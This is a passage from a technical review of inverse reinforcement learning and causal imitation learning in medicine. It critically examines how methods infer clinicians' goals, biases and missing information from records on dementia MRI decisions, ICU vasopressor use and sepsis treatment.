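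High agreement does not show that the clinicians were right, either. Yu and colleagues divided their test patients by how the weaning had gone. In what they call expert data, where clinicians inserted the tube once and the breathing trials succeeded, the IRL policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions. It matched 48.5% where clinicians inserted the tube once but the trials failed, and 63.4% where patients needed the tube more than once, which Yu and colleagues blame on wrong decisions. Agreement was therefore highest where care was worst by their own definition. They suggest that IRL finds the goals of non-experts more easily, but the equal-weights policy, which involved no inference, shows the same pattern (44.4%, 48.4% and 62.8%). A simpler explanation is that sedation was more predictable in patients who needed the tube more than once, perhaps because they spent longer on steady doses.

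Neither method could have revealed a mistake that most clinicians shared, because both treat the most common choice in a given state as the best one. The line at 47 mmHg may mark a danger that good doctors act early to avoid, as the intensivist proposed. But if doctors at this hospital had been starting vasopressors too late, the algorithm could have drawn the line in the same place, and its policy would have matched their choices just as often. Later work drops the assumption that the most common choice is best, for example by comparing clinicians with their peers or by separating errors from missing information.

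## Modelling clinicians' mistaken beliefs and biases in dementia diagnosis

The near-optimality formula treats every mistake as random, but many clinical errors are systematic. A doctor who trusts a test too much will repeatedly stop investigating too early, and an IRL algorithm can attribute this pattern only to the doctor's preferences. In *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023), the researcher instead specifies what good and bad decisions are worth, and the algorithm estimates how clinicians depart from the ideal.

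The clinical example is the decision whether to order an MRI scan of the brain when diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. A scan is not a treatment, but this decision raises the same difficulty of telling a doctor's goals from her errors.

### Fixing the goal and inferring the error

Jarrett and colleagues start with the forward problem of predicting what a decision-maker will do, given a complete description of her. A planner $F$ does this by mapping parameters $\theta$ to behaviour. The researcher sets some of these parameters, $\theta_{\text{norm}}$, as a standard, and the rest, $\theta_{\text{desc}}$, describe the decision-maker. The inverse problem is to find the $\theta_{\text{desc}}$ for which $F(\theta_{\text{norm}},\theta_{\text{desc}})$ comes closest to the recorded behaviour.

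In this scheme, ordinary IRL is the case where the reward is the unknown $\theta_{\text{desc}}$ and the planner is (nearly) optimal. Jarrett and colleagues use the scheme to build a new method, inverse bounded rational control, which puts the reward in $\theta_{\text{norm}}$ instead and estimates three numbers that measure how rationally the clinician pursues it.

The clinician in this model can't see the disease directly. She holds a belief $z$ about the patient, takes an action $u$, sees a result and moves to a new belief $z'$. She also has some idea, $m$, of how the disease progresses and how reliable the tests are. Her choices maximise

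$$V(z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\upsilon(s,u)+\gamma V(z')-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(u\mid z)}{\tilde\pi(u)}-\beta\log\frac{\sigma(m\mid z,u)}{\tilde\sigma(m)}-\eta\log\frac{\varrho_m(z'\mid z,u)}{\tilde\varrho(z')}\Big]$$

where $\upsilon$ is the reward for action $u$ when the patient's true state is $s$. Each logarithm is a charge for moving away from a default, marked with a tilde. The defaults are a habitual way of acting, an unbiased view of the disease and tests, and a reference belief about the patient.

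**Flexibility ($1/\alpha$).** A higher $\alpha$ means that the reward influences choices less, the opposite of the $\alpha$ in the near-optimality formula. Suppose a doctor habitually orders a scan at 30% of visits, and for this patient a scan is worth 2 points more than no scan. Her odds of ordering it are $(0.3/0.7)\,e^{2/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1$ she orders it 76% of the time, and with $\alpha=10$ only 34%, close to her habitual 30%.

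**Optimism ($1/\beta$).** Suppose the evidence gives a test even odds of being reliable, and the doctor's plan is worth 8 points if it is and 2 if it isn't. The model multiplies her odds on "reliable" by $e^{6/\beta}$. At $\beta=3$ she is 88% sure the test is reliable, because she would like it to work. At $\beta=1{,}000$ she stays at almost exactly 50%. A negative $\beta$ makes her pessimistic, and at $\beta=-3$ she gives the test a 12% chance of being reliable.

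When **adaptivity ($1/\eta$)** is low, there is a large penalty for moving the doctor's belief away from the reference point, so a positive result hardly changes her mind. This corresponds to confirmation bias.

The algorithm fits the numbers by searching for the values that make the clinicians' actions most probable, given the test results they had at the time.

A simulation in van der Schaar's talk *Quantitative Epistemology* (2021) shows why modelling these biases might be worthwhile. A simulated doctor gets 10 points for a correct diagnosis, loses 36 for an incorrect one and loses 1 for each further round of monitoring. One version of the doctor is too optimistic and another adapts too little. Ordinary IRL, which models neither bias, estimated the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at about 26 points for one and 27 for the other, each give or take 3. Both estimates were too low, and they were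 too close to distinguish the doctors. If a doctor must either diagnose now or score zero, she should diagnose once she is 78% sure if the penalty is 36, but at 72% if it is 26. A policy trained on the inferred reward would therefore diagnose too early, and this would be mistaken for the doctors' own preference.

### Were clinicians pessimistic about at-risk patients?

The real data come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which follows volunteers through visits six months apart. Jarrett and colleagues kept 1,626 of the 1,737 patients in its database. The hidden state is normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. At each visit the clinician has a cognitive test score and decides whether to order an MRI. Scans are informative about Alzheimer's but cost money.

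Jarrett and colleagues report only $\beta$, the optimism parameter, for this study. The last column below, calculated from the formula, shows how strongly each value would make a clinician overweight a view of the disease that predicts 10 more points.

| Patients | Estimated $\beta$ | Overweighting factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 13.3 |
| With the ApoE4 genetic risk factor | 601.74 | 1.017 |
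| Women | 920.70 | 1.011 |
| Older than 75 | 2,265.30 | 1.004 |

The estimates don't support van der Schaar's summary, in her talk, that clinicians were "overly pessimistic when diagnosing patients at risk". Jarrett and colleagues treat $\beta=1{,}000$ as neutral and write only that clinicians appeared "significantly less optimistic" about these groups. They also fitted the logarithm of $\beta$, which restricts $\beta$ to positive values, so the method could not have found pessimism. Taken literally, the estimates in the table mean that clinicians were strongly optimistic overall and close to unbiased with at-risk patients.

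Optimism here concerns the reward the researcher has set, which in the simulation is for correct and cheap diagnosis, not for good health. An optimistic doctor expects her tests to settle the diagnosis, but she does not necessarily expect the patient to be well.

The differences among the three at-risk groups probably mean little, because the bias has almost vanished once $\beta$ is in the hundreds, and behaviour at 600 is nearly the same as at 2,000. The large gap between these groups and the pooled estimate is odd. Women make up a large part of any dementia cohort, so if their value is near 900 and the pooled value is below 4, either clinicians must have been extremely optimistic about men or the pooled estimate is unstable. With $\alpha$ and $\eta$ unreported, it's also hard to rule out that some of the apparent optimism is low adaptivity, which produced similar behaviour in the simulation.

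The model also uses the same reward for every patient. If doctors think a missed diagnosis harms some patients more than others, the model can only represent that difference as a difference in bias.

### Inferring beliefs and decision boundaries

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, took a more cautious approach to the same ADNI patients by not setting a reward. Their method, INTERPOLE, infers what the clinician believed at each visit and which beliefs led her to order a scan.

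The belief $b$ assigns a probability to each of the three diagnoses. After action $a_t$ and result $z_t$ it changes by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(s')\propto\sum_{s}b_t(s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_t)\,O(z_t\mid a_t,s')$$

$T$ describes how the disease progresses and $O$ how likely each test result is in each disease state. Both are the clinician's own versions, which may be wrong. The second part of the model turns beliefs into actions:

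$$\pi(a\mid b)\propto e^{-\kappa\lVert b-\mu_a\rVert^2}$$

Each action has a typical belief $\mu_a$, and the clinician tends to take the action whose typical belief is nearest to their current belief. The decision boundary between "scan" and "no scan" is halfway between their typical beliefs, where both actions are equally likely. A larger $\kappa$ makes the switch between actions at the boundary more abrupt. The algorithm estimates $T$, $O$, $\kappa$ and the typical beliefs together by alternating between inferring the patients' hidden states and improving the parameters.

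In a second simulation, Hüyük and colleagues showed that allowing for a doctor's wrong beliefs can give a better estimate of her decision threshold. The simulated doctor thinks a test misses fewer cases than it does, and she declares a patient healthy at about 90% confidence, which in practice means stopping after two negative results. INTERPOLE, which allows for wrong beliefs, recovered the 90% threshold. A method that first learned how the test really performs, and assumed that the doctor knew this, reproduced much the same behaviour but put her threshold at about 70%.

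A doctor who starts from even odds and thinks a negative result is three times as likely in a healthy patient as in a sick one will be 90% sure that the patient is healthy after two negatives. If the true ratio is about 1.5, the same results justify only about 70%. An analyst who assumes her beliefs are accurate would conclude that she is reckless and might tell her to be more careful, when she needs the correct error rate of the test.

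Hüyük and colleagues also used the model to audit the diagnosis of real patients. In 6.5% of patients, the clinician's inferred belief jumped to near-certain deterioration immediately after a late MRI, which suggests that an earlier scan would have brought the diagnosis forward. One such patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the typical policy strongly favoured one, and could apparently have been diagnosed 12 months earlier. The audit also marked 19% of MRIs as possibly unnecessary. The model marks a scan if none of its possible results would have changed the clinician's belief much. This is fairer than judging by the actual result, since a scan that confirms what the clinician thought may still have been worth ordering.

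Both percentages call for caution because INTERPOLE predicts decisions to order an MRI poorly. Given one visit with an MRI and one without, it picks the right one about 60% of the time (an area under the ROC curve of 0.60), compared with 50% for guessing. Behaviour cloning with a neural network scored about the same, at 0.61, so the problem probably lies more with the data than with the method. ADNI is a research study that scans volunteers on a timetable, so some "decisions" to scan or not may not have involved clinical judgement. In other cases, the doctor may have known something that the database lacks. When a typical policy predicts decisions this poorly, a departure from it is little more than a reason to check the patient's file.

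Nine clinicians from four countries reviewed the output. All nine preferred the chart of changing beliefs to the raw history of tests and results, and seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function as a description of the policy. These preferences are evidence that the model is readable, but they don't show whether the doctors in the database held those beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues state that they do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions.

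### Two goals that predict the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identify a more basic obstacle in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all her rationality, biases and false beliefs, so her policy is $\pi=p(R)$. They prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$, some planner produces $\pi$ from $R$, because $p$ can be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward.

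Suppose drug A prolongs survival and drug B gives more comfort, and in the records a doctor gives A to 80% of similar patients and B to 20%. Suppose also that she values a drug for only one of these goals.

| Reading of the doctor | $Q(A)-Q(B)$ | $\alpha$ in the near-optimality formula | Predicted share given A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants survival, chooses well | +1.39 | +1 | 80% |
| Wants comfort, chooses badly | −1.39 | −1 | 80% |
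| Wants neither, follows a habit | 0 | any | 80%, from the habit alone |

As before, the choices determine only the product of $\alpha$ and the gap, which is 1.39 (the logarithm of 4) in both of the first two rows. The second doctor may be acting against her own goal by mistake, because she wrongly believes that A is the more comfortable drug. A policy that serves the first doctor's goal gives everyone A, while one that serves the second doctor's goal gives everyone B. Even a million more records of the same kind would not help us choose between these policies.

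This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping, which preserves the ranking of treatments as long as the setting stays the same. Observing clinicians in more hospitals does not reduce it, because flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the predicted choice unchanged in every setting, whereas some other ambiguities can be reduced by watching an optimal decision-maker in many settings. Armstrong and Mindermann add that for any policy a learner adopts, some reward compatible with the behaviour makes that policy's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

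Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the second reading, even though it seems contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Two minus signs turn "wants survival, chooses well" into its mirror image, so the two programs have almost the same length. The very shortest programs also include empty explanations, such as one in which a doctor is rewarded for doing precisely what she did.

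They also argue that the sensible explanation of a human being is longer than these, because it must include the exact size of every bias, but this is a conjecture and open to doubt. The empty explanations must also contain the whole policy, and if the shortest way to write down a doctor's policy uses her goals and biases, the sensible explanation may be just as short. This objection does not affect the mirror image, which causes the whole problem in choosing between drugs A and B.

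### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless, because people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. To agree, people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, which can't be learned from observing choices alone.

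In medicine some of these assumptions are easy to accept, for example, that intensivists are not trying to kill their patients. Setting $\alpha$ above zero is already an assumption of this kind, and most IRL studies make it without comment. Jarrett and colleagues make a much stronger one by fixing the whole reward. This lets them choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, but all their conclusions about bias are relative to that reward. In the simulation with the penalty of −36, the analyst instead fixed the doctor's rationality and so mistook her bias for a goal.

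Hüyük and colleagues rely less on assumptions about goals and more on assumptions about how the doctor reasons. They can recover their simulated doctor's 90% threshold because they know which disease states she considers, and because she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, although with the wrong probabilities. They can then infer how much weight she gives to positive and negative results from sequences that contain both. However, a doctor who reasoned differently could produce the same sequences.

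Evidence from outside the treatment records is the more attractive remedy. Researchers could ask the doctor in the example what she wants from the drug, or show her a trial in which B gave more comfort and see whether she switches. For dementia, they could test directly whether doctors were optimistic by asking how confident they were before each scan and checking how often they were right. A sufficiently odd planner can also account for a doctor's answers, so the remedy assumes that doctors mostly say what they mean. This is much safer than assuming that they mostly choose what is best.

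### How far a wrong model of error distorts the reward

Using an assumption to choose between rewards that explain the behaviour equally well is only useful if a slightly wrong assumption gives a slightly wrong reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard models of behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2022 theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that if the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred reward is almost always wrong too.

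A small error in the model of why clinicians occasionally choose an unusual treatment can also cause a much larger error in the inferred reward. Under the near-optimality formula with $\alpha=1$, a treatment that clinicians choose once in 1,000 times gets a value 6.9 points below that of the usual treatment, and one they choose once in 100,000 times gets a value 11.5 points below. The gap grows by two-thirds although the clinicians' behaviour differs in fewer than one decision in 1,000, and it grows without limit as the treatment becomes rarer.

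Systematic errors cause a different kind of distortion. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses a driving task in which people have limited attention and may miss hazards. IRL that assumes full attention cannot attribute driving across an ice patch to inattention, so the study lets it add a bonus for visiting ice. The medical equivalent would be an algorithm inferring that a doctor who overlooked a rising creatinine level prefers kidney damage.

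*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) reports a more reassuring result for demonstrators whose behaviour fits some reward close to the true one. A policy trained on the learned reward in a new setting does about as well as the demonstrator would, apart from the usual error due to limited data. Within limits, misjudging how random the demonstrator's behaviour is only rescales the reward.

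The reassuring result depends on the assumption that the clinician's error amounts to a small change in her goal. This is true of a doctor who slightly undervalues early diagnosis, but not of one who wants the patient to be comfortable and gives the less comfortable drug. Even when the assumption holds, the learned policy repeats the clinician's mistake.

*Supervised Reward Inference* avoids choosing a model of error by learning the link between behaviour and reward from examples. The assumptions about error then come from the examples, and in medicine someone would have to supply cases in which the doctor's true goal is known. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning people's suboptimality also assume that the way people decide stays fixed. If a doctor ordered fewer scans each year because she was getting better at reading cognitive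 tests, such a method would treat the change as mere inconsistency.

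## Separating clinical error from information missing from the record

A doctor may also look mistaken because the dataset leaves out something she knew. In the earlier example from Benac and colleagues, doctors rightly give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. The dataset omits blood pressure, so ordinary IRL counts every A as an error.

Whether researchers attribute an apparently poor treatment choice to clinical error or to missing information depends on whether they trust the data or the doctors more. Benac and colleagues trust the doctors, and their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, estimates how much information would have to be missing from the record for the doctors to have chosen well throughout. It doesn't recover the missing information, such as a blood pressure reading, or produce a policy for new patients.

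Testing for missing information lets researchers check a dataset before relying on it. If little seems to be missing, they can place more confidence in off-policy evaluation, but if a lot does, they might collect better data or use algorithms that allow for hidden factors. For example, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates treatment by a doctor who can see a patient's frailty and other illnesses, which the dataset omits. It then learns a model of the patient that accounts for these omissions.

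### The smallest change that makes the doctors right

Minimum-perturbation IRL gives each patient $n$ a set of numbers $z_n$, which stands for everything the record omits about that patient and changes the reward for that patient alone. The aim is to find the smallest changes that explain the treatments:

$$\min_{\theta,\{z_n\}}\;\sum_n\lVert z_n\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{n,t}\big\lVert a_{nt}-\pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\big\rVert\le\zeta$$

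Here $x_{nt}$ and $a_{nt}$ are the patient's recorded state and treatment in window $t$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the changed reward, $\theta$ contains the parameters of the reward that all patients share, and $\zeta$ is the mismatch the researcher will accept. If every $z_n$ is zero, this is ordinary IRL. If $z_n$ encoded the patient's entire list of treatments, it could match them perfectly without explaining any of them.

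The size of $z_n$ needs a fixed scale to mean anything. Suppose the reward contained a term $\phi z_n$ with an adjustable weight $\phi$. The algorithm could make $\phi$ a thousand times larger and $z_n$ a thousand times smaller without changing the policy. Benac and colleagues therefore use a form with no such weight:

$$r(z_n,x,a)=\bar r_\theta(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,z_{n,k,a}$$

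The first term is the shared reward. Each $\mu_k$ is a point in the space of recorded states, and the exponential is a Gaussian kernel that equals 1 at that point and falls towards zero with distance from it. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore adds about 0.5 to the reward for treatment $a$ in states close to $\mu_k$, for that patient only. The size of $z_n$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, with each coefficient counted once per patient, so a hidden kidney disease that altered forty similar decisions need not add more to it than one that altered a single decision.

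The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Set all coefficients to zero and fit the shared reward by maximum-entropy IRL.
2. Freeze the shared reward.
3. Place the kernels, by default at the centres of clusters of recorded states.
4. Adjust the coefficients, kernel positions and Q-values to make each patient's recorded treatments more probable, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero.
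5. During step 4, also penalise any change in the Q-values that apply when the coefficients are zero.

Steps 2 and 5 are meant to ensure that any improvement comes from the patient-specific coefficients. The Q-values must also stay consistent with the reward, because otherwise the policy could copy the treatments with no goal behind them. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the size means little unless the algorithm satisfies both conditions closely, but they report only match rates, likelihoods and sizes, which can't be used to check whether it did.

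Their experiments use a consistency of $\alpha=1/0.3$. With that value and only one decision, the shared reward in the blood-pressure example puts B ahead of A by $0.3\ln 3=0.33$. To make A 95% likely for a patient with low blood pressure, the coefficients have to put A ahead by 0.88 instead, a change of 1.21. Raising B from 75% to 95% for everyone else takes a change of 0.55, so the average size of the change over all patients is 0.72. If only 1% of patients had low blood pressure, B would already be 99% likely for the others and the average would be about 0.02, so the average can be very small even when the missing fact is decisive for a few patients.

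### Simulations with known hidden facts

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on three navigation tasks where they knew what was hidden. In each task, an agent crosses a square map and must turn left or right at a fork, depending on a fact the learner cannot see. Two of the tasks have a second fork, where the turn depends on either the same fact or a separate one.

The fourth test uses a simulator of a slow-growing brain tumour, in which an expert decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. More and more of the tumour measurements were hidden. The last test uses real intensive-care records.

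| Task | What the learner could see | Match, shared reward only | Match with perturbations | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fork | position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two forks, one hidden fact | position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two forks, two hidden facts | position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | all but the dormant tissue | 93.73% | 97.68% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | dormant tissue, damaged tissue, month | 91.72% | 97.17% | 0.91 |
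| Cancer | month | 87.87% | 96.26% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | all recorded features | 63.22% | 89.41% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | time and weakly predictive features | 55.24% | 90.66% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | time | 54.79% | 90.21% | 13.66 |

The navigation match rates cover only the areas around the forks. Elsewhere ordinary IRL already matched more than 99% of choices.

The perturbations grow with the number of hidden facts, and a second fork that depends on the same fact does not make them larger. The coefficients also separate the trajectories into two groups when there is one hidden fact and four when there are two, as expected. In the cancer simulator, the perturbations grow as the learner is given less information. When it was given only the month, ordinary IRL did worst around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method placed its large perturbations near those months.

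All the demonstrators in these simulations were experts, so the tests show that the size of the perturbation grows with the amount of hidden information when the decisions are good. Simulating a doctor who sometimes followed a wrong rule, with no information hidden, would have been more informative because it would show how large a perturbation can result from error alone.

### Low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV

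The real data come from 1,684 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV by adults whose mean blood pressure fell to 65 mmHg or below. Each hour, clinicians gave a vasopressor, a dose of fluid, both or neither. The full state has 14 clinical measurements and the time.

The sizes again follow a sensible pattern. The average is 13.66 when the learner is given only the time. Adding weakly predictive measurements hardly changes it, and adding the rest lowers it to 5.63. The size therefore seems to reflect how much the visible measurements help explain the treatments, not just how many there are.

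The rise in the match rate from 63.22% to 89.41% is much weaker evidence. With perturbations, the model given only the time matched 90.21% of decisions, slightly more than the model given all the variables. Time alone is not enough to choose the right treatment that often. The model can match so many decisions because it has 120 coefficients per stay (30 kernels for each of four treatments), while an average stay has only about 59 recorded hours. The penalty keeps many coefficients near zero, but when time is the only state variable, there is roughly one kernel for every two hours, which is enough to fit much of a patient's treatment after the fact.

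Benac and colleagues describe no test on held-out decisions. They point out that the strongest earlier methods matched only 50–60% of decisions on this task, but minimum-perturbation IRL has an advantage because it fits coefficients to each patient's own treatments and is then scored on those same treatments. They also ran each experiment on a single set of demonstrations, without error bars.

Some of the "missing" information may already be in the record. The listed state variables don't include the treatment the patient is currently receiving. A patient on a vasopressor at three o'clock will probably still be on it at four, and the bedside clinicians know this. The navigation task with two forks and one hidden fact has a similar gap, because the first turn reveals the second but the learner sees only the current position. An easy check would be to add the previous hour's treatment to the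 state and see how far the 5.63 falls.

The value 5.63 also does not correspond to any particular number of hidden facts. Rewards, kernels and trajectory lengths differ between the tasks, so it is not comparable with the 2.7 for two hidden facts. The size is useful for comparing versions of one dataset, but there is no threshold above which a dataset is too incomplete to use.

### Errors that look like missing facts

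If the choices of A came instead from a team following an outdated rule, minimum-perturbation IRL would return the same coefficients, and a researcher who trusts the doctors would still conclude that information is missing from the record. A closer fit would not correct this, because the coefficients can fit the team's mistake as easily as an unrecorded blood pressure. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the premise that the doctors chose well is a normative assumption, which the method cannot test.

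The method can separate consistent departures from erratic ones. A patient's coefficients stay fixed for the whole stay, so they can fit a doctor who treats one patient differently from similar patients all week. They fit poorly if the doctor gives A at noon and B at one o'clock when the patient's state is nearly the same. Some random slips may therefore be among the 10% or so of intensive-care decisions that remain unmatched. But an outdated rule, or a wrong diagnosis carried over from the first day, leads to consistent errors, which the coefficients also fit.

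The perturbations could still help in choosing which files to read. If the written notes for patients with the largest perturbations usually contain a good reason for the unusual treatment, this supports the missing-fact explanation.

### When copying works despite hidden causes

A missing fact can matter even to someone who only wants to copy the clinicians, as it does in the blood-pressure example. A policy that reproduces the recorded percentages gives A to a random 25% of patients and B to the rest, so it chooses correctly for $0.25^2+0.75^2=62.5\%$ of all patients. The doctors chose correctly for every patient, and giving B to everyone would be correct for 75%.

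Causal imitation learning studies when a policy can match the expert despite hidden causes. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the example of a driver who watches the tail light of the car in front, which drone footage doesn't show. In the example, the driver always succeeds, but a perfect copy of the driver's recorded behaviour succeeds half the time.

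They assume that the researcher can draw a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects and the hidden causes included. Let $X$ be the treatment, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ a set of recorded variables available to the policy. $Z$ meets their "π-backdoor" criterion if

$$Y\perp X\mid Z\quad\text{in the diagram without the arrows leading out of }X.$$

Deleting those arrows removes the treatment's own effect. If treatment and outcome are then unrelated among patients with the same $Z$, no hidden factor connects them, and a policy that gives each treatment as often as clinicians did for that $Z$ will match the clinicians' results. Zhang and colleagues prove that the diagram alone can guarantee this match only if such a set $Z$ exists. Without one, the match is sometimes still possible, depending on the recorded probabilities, for instance by using a recorded variable that carries the treatment's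 whole effect on the outcome.

Blood pressure fails the test because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose instead that A and B work equally well and doctors gave whichever the pharmacy had in stock. The records would show the same 75/25 split and minimum-perturbation IRL would find the same perturbations, but copying the doctors would do no harm. A researcher therefore can't tell from the size of a perturbation whether the missing fact matters for copying.

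Other information in the record can also make up for a missing fact. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns that the learner cannot hear. The learner can match the driver perfectly if it sees all the cars whose positions determine the horn, but it succeeds only half the time without the side camera that shows some of them. Similarly, a learner could imitate a doctor who acts on a nurse's spoken warning if the chart contains everything that led to the warning.

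Adding a recorded variable can make an imitation policy worse. In a simulated driving task, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the distribution of the imitation policy's results and that of the expert's. The gap was 0.0018 when the policy used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 when it also used the braking of a car to the left.

The number of blood tests could play the same role in a hospital. Cautious doctors order more tests, and so do doctors whose patients look ill in ways the chart doesn't record. If cautious doctors also give smaller doses, the learned policy will give smaller doses to patients with many tests, and therefore to sicker patients, even if no doctor ever reduced a dose because a patient was sicker.

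Checking each decision separately is not enough for a sequence of treatments, because an early choice may depend on a hidden fact that also affects the expert's next choice. A copy that gets the first choice wrong can then spoil the second. Kumor and colleagues work backwards from the last decision, assuming all later decisions already follow the copied policy. A later decision can sometimes cancel the effect of an earlier mistake.

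Newer work relaxes some of the limits. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that a learner with access to the history can, under certain conditions, match an expert who knows a hidden fact. But the learner has to act for itself during training, so it can't learn this way from existing hospital records alone. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates facts that only the expert sees from disturbances that neither expert nor learner sees, and uses earlier parts of the trajectory to correct for the disturbances.

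Long tasks were another obstacle. In simulated mazes, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, found that causally adjusted cloning achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate on a medium maze but only 30.8% on a task of more than 1,000 steps. Methods that ignored hidden causes almost never succeeded, while the researchers' own algorithms averaged about 90%. To keep the calculation manageable, these algorithms adjust for a fixed window of recent steps. This assumes that influences don't reach far back, which might not hold for an unrecorded chronic illness.

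Every method that relies on a causal diagram needs someone with medical knowledge to draw it, because treatment records alone can't show whether an unrecorded fact affects the outcome. Minimum-perturbation IRL avoids the need for a diagram by assuming that the doctors were right.

### Using outcomes to tell the difference

If doctors have a good reason for treating two apparently identical patients differently, the patients' outcomes should reflect it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) builds a test on this idea and applies it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score, calculated from nine facts about the patient, was arguably a better guide to whom to admit than the doctors' judgment. Admitting only the patients who scored above 1 would have been the right decision for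 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, and would have missed only slightly more of those who needed care.

Alur and colleagues then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, and checked how swapping the decisions within each pair would affect accuracy. The swap would make the decisions less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in two. If the doctors had known nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, the split should have been about even. So the doctors had useful information that the score lacked, and still made less accurate decisions overall. Error and missing information can occur together, and a method that assumes only one of them will overlook the other.

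The information was missing from the score but may have been elsewhere in the chart. The test also does not account for the possibility that the decision changes the outcome. This is a modest problem for admission, although admitted patients may be more likely to get one of the urgent procedures that count as a bad outcome. It would be a serious problem for vasopressors, which are given specifically to change the outcome.

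Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, come closer to separating clinical error from missing information. They used 246,265 emergency visits to predict which patients had a blocked coronary artery, and found that doctors left many apparently high-risk patients untested. Missing information explained part of this. For some patients they had electrocardiograms, which the main model did not use, and adding these lowered the predicted risk of every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

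But the untested high-risk patients had serious heart problems within 30 days at rates well above the thresholds at which guidelines recommend testing. Some shifts tested more than others, and patients have little control over which shift treats them. Among high-risk patients, the death rate over the following year was 2.5 percentage points (32%) lower for those who arrived during the shifts that tested most. A doctor's private knowledge can't easily explain this difference, because patients on different shifts appeared alike.

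Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, explains why such extra evidence is necessary. If a decision-maker's goals may depend on every recorded characteristic, or if the unseen outcomes could be anything, then any pattern of choices is consistent with accurate predictions and some private information. Researchers can test for mistakes once they assume that some characteristics are not part of the goal and put limits on the unseen outcomes. Rambachan used the nearly random assignment of judges to defendants in New York City to estimate that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting who would fail to appear in court. A comparable study of vasopressors would need patients who were assigned to more and less aggressive doctors largely by chance.

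## Using peers' decisions to find poor treatment choices

A study like Rambachan's depends on cases being assigned to decision-makers at random, and hospitals seldom assign patients that way. If the most experienced intensivist takes the sickest patients, more of her patients will die, and a ranking by deaths would put her near the bottom. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, therefore compare each patient's treatment with what most clinicians do for patients in a similar state, rather than judging it by the outcome.

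Their method runs maximum-entropy IRL twice. The first run learns a reward from all the trajectories. The researchers then score each trajectory by how far its treatments fall below the best ones under that reward, drop the worst-scoring share and learn a second reward from the rest. They drop whole trajectories because they expect a trajectory with a few visibly poor decisions to contain others that the score doesn't detect.

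The data come from MIMIC-IV and cover 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. For each condition, a clustering algorithm sorted patients into 200 states, using 14 measurements for low blood pressure but apparently only five for sepsis. Each state has a reward between −1 and 1.

The treatment lists are short. The four options for low blood pressure are nothing, vasopressors, a rapid dose of epinephrine, or both drug treatments. Fluids are not listed, so on a literal reading a doctor who gave a litre of fluid and no drug counts as having done nothing. The five options for sepsis are nothing, ventilation, steroids, antibiotics, and drugs that act on the blood vessels or heart. This list includes no combinations, although patients with severe sepsis often need several of these treatments at once.

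### Scoring a trajectory

The score uses the average reward of the states that follow a treatment:

$$E(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s')$$

The loss at each step is the gap between $E$ for the best treatment, $a^*$, and $E$ for the treatment the patient received. Bovenzi and colleagues take a geometric mean of exponentials of these losses, which simplifies to

$$C=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[E(s_t,a^*_t)-E(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big)$$

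A trajectory with losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 has an average loss of 0.2 and scores $e^{-0.2}=0.82$. One with three losses of 0.05 scores 0.95, and one whose losses are all 0 scores 1.

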